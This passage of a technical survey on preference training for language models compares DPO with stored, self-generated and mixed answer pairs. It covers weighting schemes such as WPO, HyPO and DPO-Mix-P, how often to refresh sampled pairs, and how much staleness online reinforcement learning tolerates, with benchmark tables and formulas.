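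The result was very different when the preferred response in every pair came from the same source. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard and WildBench, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests, and on LiveBench, whose questions have known answers.

| One-sided pairs | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
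| Either answer can be chosen | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Own answer always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Own answer always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

Always rejecting the model's own answer left it slightly worse than no training. A similar failure in *More is Less* could have come from wrong labels, because no judge had compared the answers. Here the chosen answers had high scores and the rejected ones low scores, so wrong labels are a much less likely cause. This result is therefore better evidence that models learn to recognize who wrote an answer. Wider score gaps may also have contributed to the failure. In a separate test, models trained on pairs with scores at least four points apart averaged 5.4 points lower than models trained on pairs two or three points apart.

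*What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems to contradict this. It also started from the Tulu 3 SFT model and always rejected the model's own answers, but the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 12.7% to 37.6%. One important difference is that the rejected answers came from the current model throughout training, so the downward pushes largely cancelled. For small $\beta$, what remains is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[-\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

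The first term is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, and the second keeps the model near the reference. With a fixed batch, the cancellation stops as soon as the model changes, and training keeps pushing the model away from its old answers. This could explain the different outcomes, but nobody has tested it directly. The safer version also adds little over supervised fine-tuning alone. On prompts from a second dataset, Open Assistant 2, DPO scored 19.0% and supervised fine-tuning 18.7%.

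A small share of one-sided pairs may be enough. In the same paper, using the model's own answer as the rejected one in 10% of the data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Using it in 20% of the data did no better.

When building such pairs, engineers should check how often each model's response wins. If the other model's response wins 95% of the time, a rule based only on authorship will pick the winner 95% of the time, even when the judge is perfect. Using a much stronger model can therefore reproduce the worst row of the table, while using several models about as strong as the one being trained makes authorship less informative.

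*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) combines on-policy and off-policy text within each answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much stronger model, writes the first two to eight tokens, and the model being trained finishes the answer. The model produces five such answers per prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst of them. In one example, the model had declined to describe a specific event, but the opening "A few years ago" led it to tell a detailed story.

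| Pairs for DPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's answers | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Own answers | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Own answers with Qwen's openings | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

Using two answers per prompt with borrowed openings worked about as well as using five ordinary answers. But Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and opening length for their method, while the runs on the model's own answers used settings from earlier work, so part of their method's advantage may come from tuning. The story about a past event also shows that an answer with a higher reward isn't necessarily more honest.

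### Weighting pairs by likelihood

Developers can also keep the stored pairs and give more weight to those the current model is more likely to produce. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a thought experiment. Suppose the current model samples pairs of answers endlessly, and only those that match a labelled pair in the dataset are kept. Each labelled pair would then appear in proportion to the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its two answers. Weighting the stored pairs by that product would have the same effect without any sampling.

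The probability of a whole answer is too small to use directly. At 0.5 per token, a 200-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) therefore uses a geometric mean over the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}}=-\,w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma(m),$$

$$w(x,y)=\Bigg(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{s_t}\Bigg)^{1/T},\qquad s_t=\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2.$$

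Here $m$ is the DPO margin and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The term $s_t$, a sum over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, equals the average probability of a token that the model samples at position $t$. Dividing by $s_t$ stops prompts on which the model is confident from getting more weight. If three tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, $s_t$ is 0.57, and dividing each probability by it gives 1.22, 0.51 and 0.02. An answer sampled from such distributions gets a weight of about 0.90. Training treats the weights as constants, so the model can't lower the loss just by making answers less likely.

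*InCo-DPO* reports typical weights above 0.9 for a model's own answers and below 0.6 for other models' answers. The following example uses similar values, and its last column uses only the rejected answer's weight.

| Pair | Weight of chosen answer | Weight of rejected answer | WPO weight of the pair | Rejected answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own decent answer over own poor answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
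| Stronger model's excellent answer over own poor answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

DPO would start by giving both pairs equal weight. WPO gives the second pair about half the weight of the first, although the second contains the better answer. This is a drawback when the model is unlikely to generate the best answers, because DPO depends heavily on the quality of chosen answers. The pair's weight increases only if that answer becomes more likely during training.

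Zhou and colleagues tested a version of WPO that avoids this problem by weighting pairs by the rejected answer alone. It worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the chosen answer alone did worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. These results fit Ren and Sutherland's account, in which the damage comes from pushing down answers that are already improbable. The rejected-only version is probably the better one to try first when the chosen answers are excellent but unfamiliar to the model.

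Zhou and colleagues compared WPO with DPO on UltraFeedback's stored pairs and on a hybrid dataset. For the hybrid data, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4-turbo wrote a sixth and scored all six. The chosen answer had a high score, and the rejected answer scored at least one point less. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, averaged over five training runs.

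| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO, stored pairs | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO, stored pairs | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO, hybrid pairs | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| WPO, hybrid pairs | 42.0 | 45.8 |

WPO added 3.8 and 5.6 points on stored pairs without any new answers. Without the correction for confidence, Mistral's gain was only 1.4 points. The hybrid data added far more than the weighting did, but GPT-4-turbo wrote some of those answers and scored all of them. AlpacaEval also uses GPT-4-turbo as both the judge and the opponent, so the models may partly have learned to write answers that it rates highly.

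WPO can also damage skills that AlpacaEval hardly measures. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, Llama scored 75.8% before training, 75.1% after DPO on the hybrid pairs and 66.7% after WPO on the same pairs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting doesn't fully close the gap between off-policy and on-policy data.

### Fresh samples without labels

WPO only reweights answers already in the data, so it can't correct an answer that no pair contains. Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which Song and colleagues derived from their coverage theorems, samples new answers but doesn't label them. It adds the KL penalty that online reinforcement learning uses:

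$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Each update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of stored pairs and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample an answer $y$ to each of a batch of prompts from the current model.
3. For each sample, multiply $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ by the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, treating the log-ratio as a constant.
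4. Add $\lambda$ times the average of these products to the DPO loss and update the model.

If a sampled answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model, the extra term pushes its probability back down, and pushes harder the further it has risen. In the earlier three-answer example, the unseen answer's probability had risen from 0.001 to 0.9. HyPO would lower it, even if a judge would have preferred that answer. HyPO can therefore limit drift, but it also pushes down improvements. It requires sampling new answers from the model throughout training, but not a judge, reward model or critic.

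Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarization with Pythia models, with three runs per model size. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries in 46.4% of comparisons and DPO's in 42.2%. The KL divergence from the reference model was 27.1 for HyPO and 44.9 for DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a divergence of 49.0, compared with 44.4% and 69.0 for DPO. PPO had higher win rates than either method.

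The general chat experiment trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO's extra penalty seems to have prevented some of the decline, but a larger $\beta$ or a shorter run also limits drift. A useful control would be DPO stopped at the same KL divergence as HyPO.

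*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses unlabelled samples differently. The model learns from stored pairs whose two answers are about equally likely under the reference model, and the unlabelled samples are used to control the size of the updates. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses the name HyPO, but for a different method, so results reported under that name may describe either one.

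### Sampling from blends of two models

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, change how the model samples the answers. Their method, DPO-Mix-P, uses no outside answers, so it mixes two versions of the same model rather than on-policy and off-policy data. Some pairs contain two ordinary samples from the current model. In the others, the two answers come from different blends of the current model and the reference:

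$$y_1\sim\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2},\qquad y_2\sim\pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}.$$

Each blend is rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. The first blend exaggerates the changes made by training, and the second lies halfway between the current model and the reference. Suppose the reference gives two tokens equal probability and the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The first blend then gives the likelier token a probability of 0.89, and the second gives it 0.67. A program computes either blend by running both models and combining their logits at every token.

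The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest when two answers have equal rewards and nearly flat when their rewards are far apart. At a gap of three points, its slope is less than a fifth of its maximum, so DPO corrects the estimated gap much more weakly. DPO-Mix-P compensates by sampling such pairs more often, using the model's implied rewards to guess which pairs have large gaps. In theory, each update then cancels the main part of the remaining error and leaves a part proportional to that error's square.

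With uniform sampling, the error after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$, and Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, it can't shrink faster than by a constant factor per update. With DPO-Mix-P, the bound is $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. But the proof assumes exact gradients, a separate score for each answer, and a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model. With noisy gradients, the error is only guaranteed to fall quickly to a level set by the noise. Real training also replaces the uniform sampler with the model's own distribution, so the speed-up doesn't directly apply.

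The measured gains from DPO-Mix-P are modest. After three rounds on safety prompts, it beat the reference model in 80.7% of comparisons, compared with 78.3% for DPO on samples from the current model and 73.3% for DPO on samples from the reference model. On general prompts, the rates were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%, and the lead over DPO on current-model samples was smaller than the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the comparisons, so these results don't rule out over-optimization.

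### The methods side by side

Li and Khashabi compared SimpleMix with HyPO and DPO-Mix-P, using the same number of stored or labelled pairs for each. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

| Method | New answers needed | Tulu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | Tulu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, stored pairs | None | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
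| DPO, own pairs | For every pair, labelled | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| HyPO | Throughout training, unlabelled | 18.1 | 18.2 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| DPO-Mix-P | From both blends, labelled | 17.3 | 17.8 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| SimpleMix | For half the pairs, labelled | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

SimpleMix came first in every column and had the highest average on the eight other benchmarks each time. Its lead over HyPO and DPO-Mix-P was 1.5 to 3.4 points, which is close to sampling error in any one comparison, but chance is unlikely to explain all of such a consistent lead. The larger concern is that SimpleMix's own developers ran the test. The shared $\beta$ and learning rate came from trials with DPO, so they probably suit SimpleMix, which uses the ordinary DPO loss, better than HyPO, whose penalty also needs tuning. An independent team would have to tune each method separately to confirm the ranking.

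WPO wasn't in that test, but *InCo-DPO* compared it with DPO trained on the model's own answers. The WPO runs added one answer from Qwen2.5-72B to four of the model's own. WPO had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than DPO for Gemma-2-9B (72.3% vs. 68.4%) but a lower one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (36.1% vs. 48.1%). The mixed data alone probably didn't cause Llama's lower score, because WPO also scored 13 points below DPO when both used Llama's answers with borrowed openings. WPO's weighting or its settings evidently didn't suit Llama.

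Gemma's other results better fit the reasoning behind WPO, which is that weighting should help most when the answers are least like the model's own. With borrowed openings, Gemma's answers had an average weight of 0.90, and WPO beat DPO by 1.2 points. When Gemma rewrote Qwen's complete answers in its own words, the average weight was 0.68, and WPO's lead grew to 7.3 points.

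## Refreshing the pairs as the model changes

As training changes a model, its earlier answers become less representative of what it now writes. By the end of a long run on one fixed batch of those answers, the model might rarely write anything like them. The coverage improvement principle gives one reason to expect new answers from the updated model to help, but it doesn't determine how often to sample them.

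### From one batch to every step

*MaPPO* (2025) describes the usual way to train in rounds. Engineers split the prompts into equal parts. In each round, they freeze the current model, sample two answers from it for every prompt in one part, use a reward model to pick the better answer, and train on the resulting pairs. Using more parts makes each round shorter, and when each part is a single training batch, the method is online DPO.

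If training uses each prompt only once, refreshing the pairs more often doesn't require more answers. The table is for 60,000 prompts, with 60 prompts per update and two answers per prompt.

| Schedule | Updates between refreshes | Batches sampled | Prompts per batch | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | No refresh | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Ten rounds | 100 | 10 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
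| Semi-online | 10 | 100 | 600 | 120,000 |
| Online | 1 | 1,000 | 60 | 120,000 |

Switching between generating answers and training adds overhead. At each refresh, the team has to copy the new weights to the machines that generate text, and training may have to wait for the slowest answer in the batch. The total number of answers increases only if the team goes through its prompts several times and generates new answers each time.

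Some schedules also keep older pairs. *SVSR* (2026), a method for teaching image-reading models to check and correct their own reasoning, stores pairs in a buffer that starts with examples from supervised fine-tuning. At regular intervals during training, it adds new pairs and can drop outdated ones. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) trains for three rounds and combines each round's new pairs with half of an existing preference dataset.

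Iterative DPO appeared in 2023, with reward models labelling each new batch. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues introduced online DPO, which collects new pairs at every training step. A large language model judged each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any position bias. On a summarization task, the win rate of offline DPO against the SFT model dropped sharply at around step 3,500, while that of online DPO kept rising. People could hardly have labelled pairs at that pace, since it took about 256,000 samples to change the model's behaviour visibly.

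Fresh answers didn't make up for a weak judge. With the large PaLM 2-L as the judge during training, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons. It won 47% with PaLM 2-S and only 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which was the same size as the model being trained. Offline DPO had learned from human labels, and their better quality outweighed the age of its pairs when the online judge was weak.

A reward model can also become outdated, because it learned from answers that earlier models wrote. When Guo and colleagues used a fixed reward model as the judge instead of PaLM 2-L, the resulting model won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the model trained using PaLM 2-L. The two judges may also have differed in other ways, so the age of their training data is only one possible reason.

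### Lanchantin and colleagues' test of the interval

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested the refresh interval directly. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes, from 1 (online DPO) to infinity (offline DPO). The starting model also generated the offline pairs, so every run learned from the model's own answers, and the runs differed in how recent those answers were.

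For mathematics, a program checked the final answers to problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. Each pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. The table shows percentage accuracy on three test sets.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
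| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO added 6.3 points on Math500, and refreshing the pairs every 100 updates added 11.5. Refreshing more often brought no further measurable gain. The last four rows are too close to rank, especially since the reported errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points on Math500 come from repeated tests of the same model and don't include differences between training runs.

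The open-ended test used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Athene-RM-8B, a reward model, scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores on Arena-Hard, each with two judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
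|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

On AlpacaEval, refreshing the pairs every ten updates ($s = 10$) achieved nearly all of online DPO's gain with either judge, whereas offline DPO achieved less than half of it. The exception was Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, where the $s = 10$ run scored seven points below online DPO and GRPO scored highest.

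In the mathematics test, the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the answers, while the offline run kept the original reference. Part of the five-point gap on Math500 may therefore come from the reference updates, and an offline run with the same updates would have shown how much. The open-ended test is better evidence that refreshing the answers matters, because every run kept the original reference and the gap was much larger.

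The variety of answers may have contributed to the gain in Kim and colleagues' summarization experiment, but it probably doesn't explain the gap here. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the offline run's samples throughout training, which suggests that the run kept drawing new answers from the starting model. If so, it used about as many different answers as the other runs.

The very high win rates still call for some caution. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter model won 62.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons after online DPO, compared with 43.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the smaller model's Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on WildChat evidently taught it a good deal about how to score well with automatic judges, but weakened other skills. Training on both kinds of prompts together avoided the loss, and the model scored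 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval.

The experiment covers only one starting model, which had already been through extensive post-training, so it doesn't test whether frequent refreshes would rescue a weak model such as Phi-2. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed DP3O to avoid repeated sampling, also found that iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO with Pythia models.

### What goes wrong during long runs

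Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. Refreshing the pairs every 100 updates ($s = 100$) worked well for mathematics but was too unstable to use on open-ended prompts. One likely reason is that the model went through the 1,000 prompts about three times before each refresh. The open-ended runs also used a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which allows the model to move further from the reference model.

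Raising epsilon, a small constant in the standard optimizer, Adam, made divergence less common. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus epsilon. If the gradient is steady at one millionth and epsilon is $10^{-8}$, the parameter moves by 99% of the learning rate, even though the gradient may be mostly noise. With an epsilon of $10^{-4}$, it moves by only 1%. A larger epsilon slows learning, but a higher learning rate can compensate.

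#### Answers that grow or shrink

When a reward model scored the answers, they tended to get longer as online and semi-online training went on. Reward models often favour length, so training that keeps sampling new answers keeps reinforcing longer ones. Lanchantin and colleagues divided the reward by length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. This avoids selecting the checkpoint that has exploited the length bias most, but it doesn't stop answers from growing during training. Other remedies are a less biased reward model or a length penalty in the loss. In the three-round test in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, the version that combined a length penalty with two other safeguards had the highest length-controlled win rate.

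Guo and colleagues cut the average answer from about 120 tokens to 90 or 40 by instructing the judge to prefer short or very short answers, respectively. Human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26, the last barely above the SFT model's 3.19. Raters also preferred online DPO's longer answers to the other methods' answers of similar length, so the longer answers weren't just padding.

On mathematics, answers could instead become extremely short when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference model and sped up training, and accuracy on the validation problems fell too. The model's shorter solutions were more often correct at the start of training, so training on the pairs favored short answers as well as correct ones. Updating the reference together with the sampled answers prevented this, and answers then gradually grew longer. It isn't clear why this worked, because a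 fixed reference is supposed to limit how far the model moves away from it.

Moving the reference has a price. Suppose each round reaches the exact optimum for the same reward $r$, and the trained model then becomes the next reference. After $K$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Ten rounds with $\beta = 0.1$ thus have the same optimum as one round with $\beta = 0.01$. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, one round multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7, and ten rounds multiply it by about 22,000. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model still weakens with every update of the reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) adds that if noisy labels distort the model in one round, the next round starts from a distorted reference,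 so errors can build up and worsen over-optimization.

#### Loss of variety

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. For example, the entropy is 0.65 for probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, but 0.15 for probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. On mathematics, the average entropy of the sampled answers fell steeply in both DPO and GRPO runs, even when answer length stayed stable. Offline DPO showed no fall, but its samples came from the unchanged starting model, so this measurement couldn't have detected one. Entropy fell less on open-ended prompts, perhaps because a reward model rewards gradual improvements.

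Low entropy makes the samples similar, so they tend to be all right or all wrong and yield no pair. When the researchers trained on both tasks together, they already had to skip roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch for lack of a usable pair.

They added entropy to the training objective at four strengths to keep it up, but it didn't stay reliably stable. Three other changes to the loss also brought no clear benefit: pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, adding the GRPO loss, and adding a term that raises the probability of chosen answers. The last is meant for runs in which chosen answers become less likely, which hardly happened here. This fits the idea that training on a model's own recent answers avoids much of the squeezing effect, although other features of the runs could also explain it.

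### How much staleness reinforcement learning tolerates

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared how well several algorithms learn from old samples. The experiments trained a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to summarize posts for 256 updates, with new samples every 1 to 64 updates. PPO did best with fresh samples but got worse as they aged. Online DPO was the most robust, and it was the only method that still learned reasonably well with 64 updates per refresh, or four batches of samples in the whole run. Larger policies were more robust to old samples, but using a larger reward model did not improve robustness.

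DPO may be robust to old data because it trains on the contrast between two answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the better of two samples was not robust to old data. DPO also gives less weight to pairs as the model learns to rank them correctly, which may help by limiting how much an old batch continues to change the model.

This tolerance allows generation and training to run at the same time on different GPUs, with the model learning from answers one step old. With Llama 3.1 8B, this asynchronous version of online DPO matched the ordinary version's 57.2% win rate against human-written answers and took 38% less time. On grade-school mathematics, a model with a billion parameters reached 52.6% in 129 minutes, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes for the ordinary version.

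In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained on much staler samples. Ordinary GRPO runs often make about four updates per batch of samples. This paper's runs made up to 1,024, so the model sampled only four batches over 4,096 updates. The table shows training time and average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. μ-GRPO is their modified method.

| Model | GRPO, refresh every 4 | GRPO, refresh every 1,024 | μ-GRPO, refresh every 1,024 | Hours, GRPO every 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
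|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

Without changes to the algorithm, old samples lowered performance by 4 to 9 points. GRPO's clipping rule restricts further changes in a token's probability once it has moved more than 20% since sampling. In a very old batch, many tokens have moved that far, so learning slows. Relaxing the rule restored fast early learning, but training later collapsed.

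Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to answers that had scored below their group's average. Repeated updates can make one token in such an answer extremely unlikely. The tokens after it then follow text that the model would hardly ever write, but training continues to lower their probability. Ignoring these later tokens prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the very unlikely tokens didn't. μ-GRPO therefore relaxes the clipping rule and drops a below-average answer once any of its tokens has fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original probability. This removed only 0.2% to 4% of tokens on average.

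μ-GRPO's lead over standard GRPO partly reflects the new update rule, so it doesn't show that stale answers are better. A fairer comparison keeps the rule the same. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, μ-GRPO scored 47.7% when it refreshed every 4 updates and 48.0% when it refreshed every 1,024. With a single batch for all 4,096 updates, it scored 45.7%, so a few refreshes were worth a little over two points. These scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test problems themselves, which flatters all the runs and can hide a late decline.

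Other results are less encouraging. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and two related algorithms, and average accuracy fell for all three as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. A correction for stale tokens helped at every setting but didn't remove the decline. μ-GRPO also fell two points short on this model. *BAPO* (2025) reports that with GRPO, entropy falls faster and training becomes less stable as the samples age. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept training stable with samples up to 128 updates old by lowering the learning rate whenever a few samples began to dominate the update.

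The learning rate matters because it determines how far the model moves between refreshes. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the refresh interval on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Training was stable when the product of the two was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore meant halving the learning rate. This saves no refreshes for the same total amount of learning, because the model then learns half as much from each update.

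The thresholds don't carry over to other set-ups. Tian and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter Llama on different data with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and four updates per refresh, a product of $4\times10^{-6}$. By the other study's figures, that run should have collapsed after about 32 updates, but it trained successfully. The warning signs are also unreliable. Song, Xu and colleagues found that unstable runs could improve at first, and that near the threshold, successive gradients became more alike only shortly before the collapse.

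### Choosing the interval

No experiment has tested a general rule for when to refresh the pairs, so this rule is a judgement. It is based on measurements of how far the model drifts between refreshes and how much time each refresh adds.

If one update takes $u$ seconds, including its share of sampling and scoring, and each refresh adds $g$ seconds for copying weights and waiting, then refreshing every $s$ updates gives an average time of $u + g/s$ seconds per update. With $u = 30$ and $g = 60$, online DPO, which refreshes after every update, takes 90 seconds per update. Refreshing every ten updates reduces this to 36 seconds, and every hundred to 30.6. Since an interval of ten gives most of the possible saving, there is little reason to risk a much longer one unless refreshes are unusually slow.

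Drift here means the KL divergence of the current model from the version that wrote the last batch. A few hundred answers sampled from the current model just before each refresh are enough for a rough estimate. What counts as too much has to come from a pilot run:

1. Start with a refresh every 10 updates for open-ended prompts, or every 50 to 100 for problems with an automatic checker. Refresh at least once per pass through the prompts.
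2. Train a second copy for the same number of updates with an interval one-fifth as long, and compare the two using a judge that took no part in training.
3. If the second copy is clearly better, halve the longer interval and repeat. If not, keep the longer interval, or double it and test again if refreshes still take more than about a tenth of the total time.
4. Record the drift at the longest interval that worked. During the full run, refresh whenever drift reaches that level, even if the planned number of updates hasn't passed.
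5. After raising the learning rate, shorten the interval in proportion, and check the drift again.

Refreshing more often doesn't fix a biased judge or a loss of variety, so practitioners should track answer length, entropy and the share of prompts that yield no pair, as well as drift. If people supply the labels, even refreshing every ten updates may be impractical. A sensible compromise is then to run three or four large rounds with a low learning rate, stopping each round as soon as newly sampled answers no longer improve.

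## How much of the gap with online reinforcement learning the pairs explain

Offline DPO usually does worse than online reinforcement learning, but a typical comparison changes four things at once: who wrote the answers, how recent they are, whether a separate reward model labels them, and which loss is used to train on the labels. The first two are properties of the pairs, and the obvious explanation for the gap is that offline DPO's answers are old and not written by the model being trained. However, the reward model and the loss can also affect the result. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) separates the source of the answers from the type of feedback in much the same way, and places online DPO between offline DPO and reinforcement learning.

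The main experiments each change a different combination.

| Comparison | Authorship changes | Freshness changes | Source of labels changes | Loss changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, stored pairs against online training | Slightly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tang and colleagues, the same answers in and out of order | No | Yes | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues, DPO on stored dialogue pairs against repeated DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
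| Xu and colleagues, repeated DPO on dialogue against PPO | No | Somewhat | No | Yes |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline against online DPO | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO against GRPO | No | No | No | Yes |

It isn't obvious that online reinforcement learning should outperform offline DPO, because in many set-ups its reward model learns from the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed DP3O, point out that, by the data processing inequality, passing data through a second model can't add information about what people prefer. New answers from the policy don't add any either until someone judges them. If online training still does better under these conditions, it must be making better use of the same pairs.

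### The same loss, online and offline

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the founding controlled study in 2024. They used the IPO loss for both kinds of training. If $\Delta$ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, the loss for a pair is

$$\left(\beta\Delta-\tfrac12\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss is lowest when the gap $\Delta$ is 5. The DPO loss always falls as the gap widens, but the IPO loss rises once the gap passes 5, so training narrows the gap again.

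The experiment had four steps:

1. The team took stored pairs from four datasets: OpenAI's summarization data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
2. They trained a T5 language model with 11 billion parameters on the original labels and relabelled every pair with it. This model stood in for human judgement from then on.
3. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs.
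4. For online training, a preference model of the same size first learned from those pairs, then labelled new answers from the current policy.

The large judge compared each trained policy with a strong fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts. Online training generally had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was largest on summarization and helpfulness.

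Poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap. Their curves pool several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, whereas the online runs used a single setting that earlier work had tuned for summarization. Who wrote the answers probably isn't the main cause either. Before preference training, the team had fine-tuned the policy on both answers in every pair, so the stored answers were already fairly close to its own. The remaining candidates are freshness and the separate preference model.

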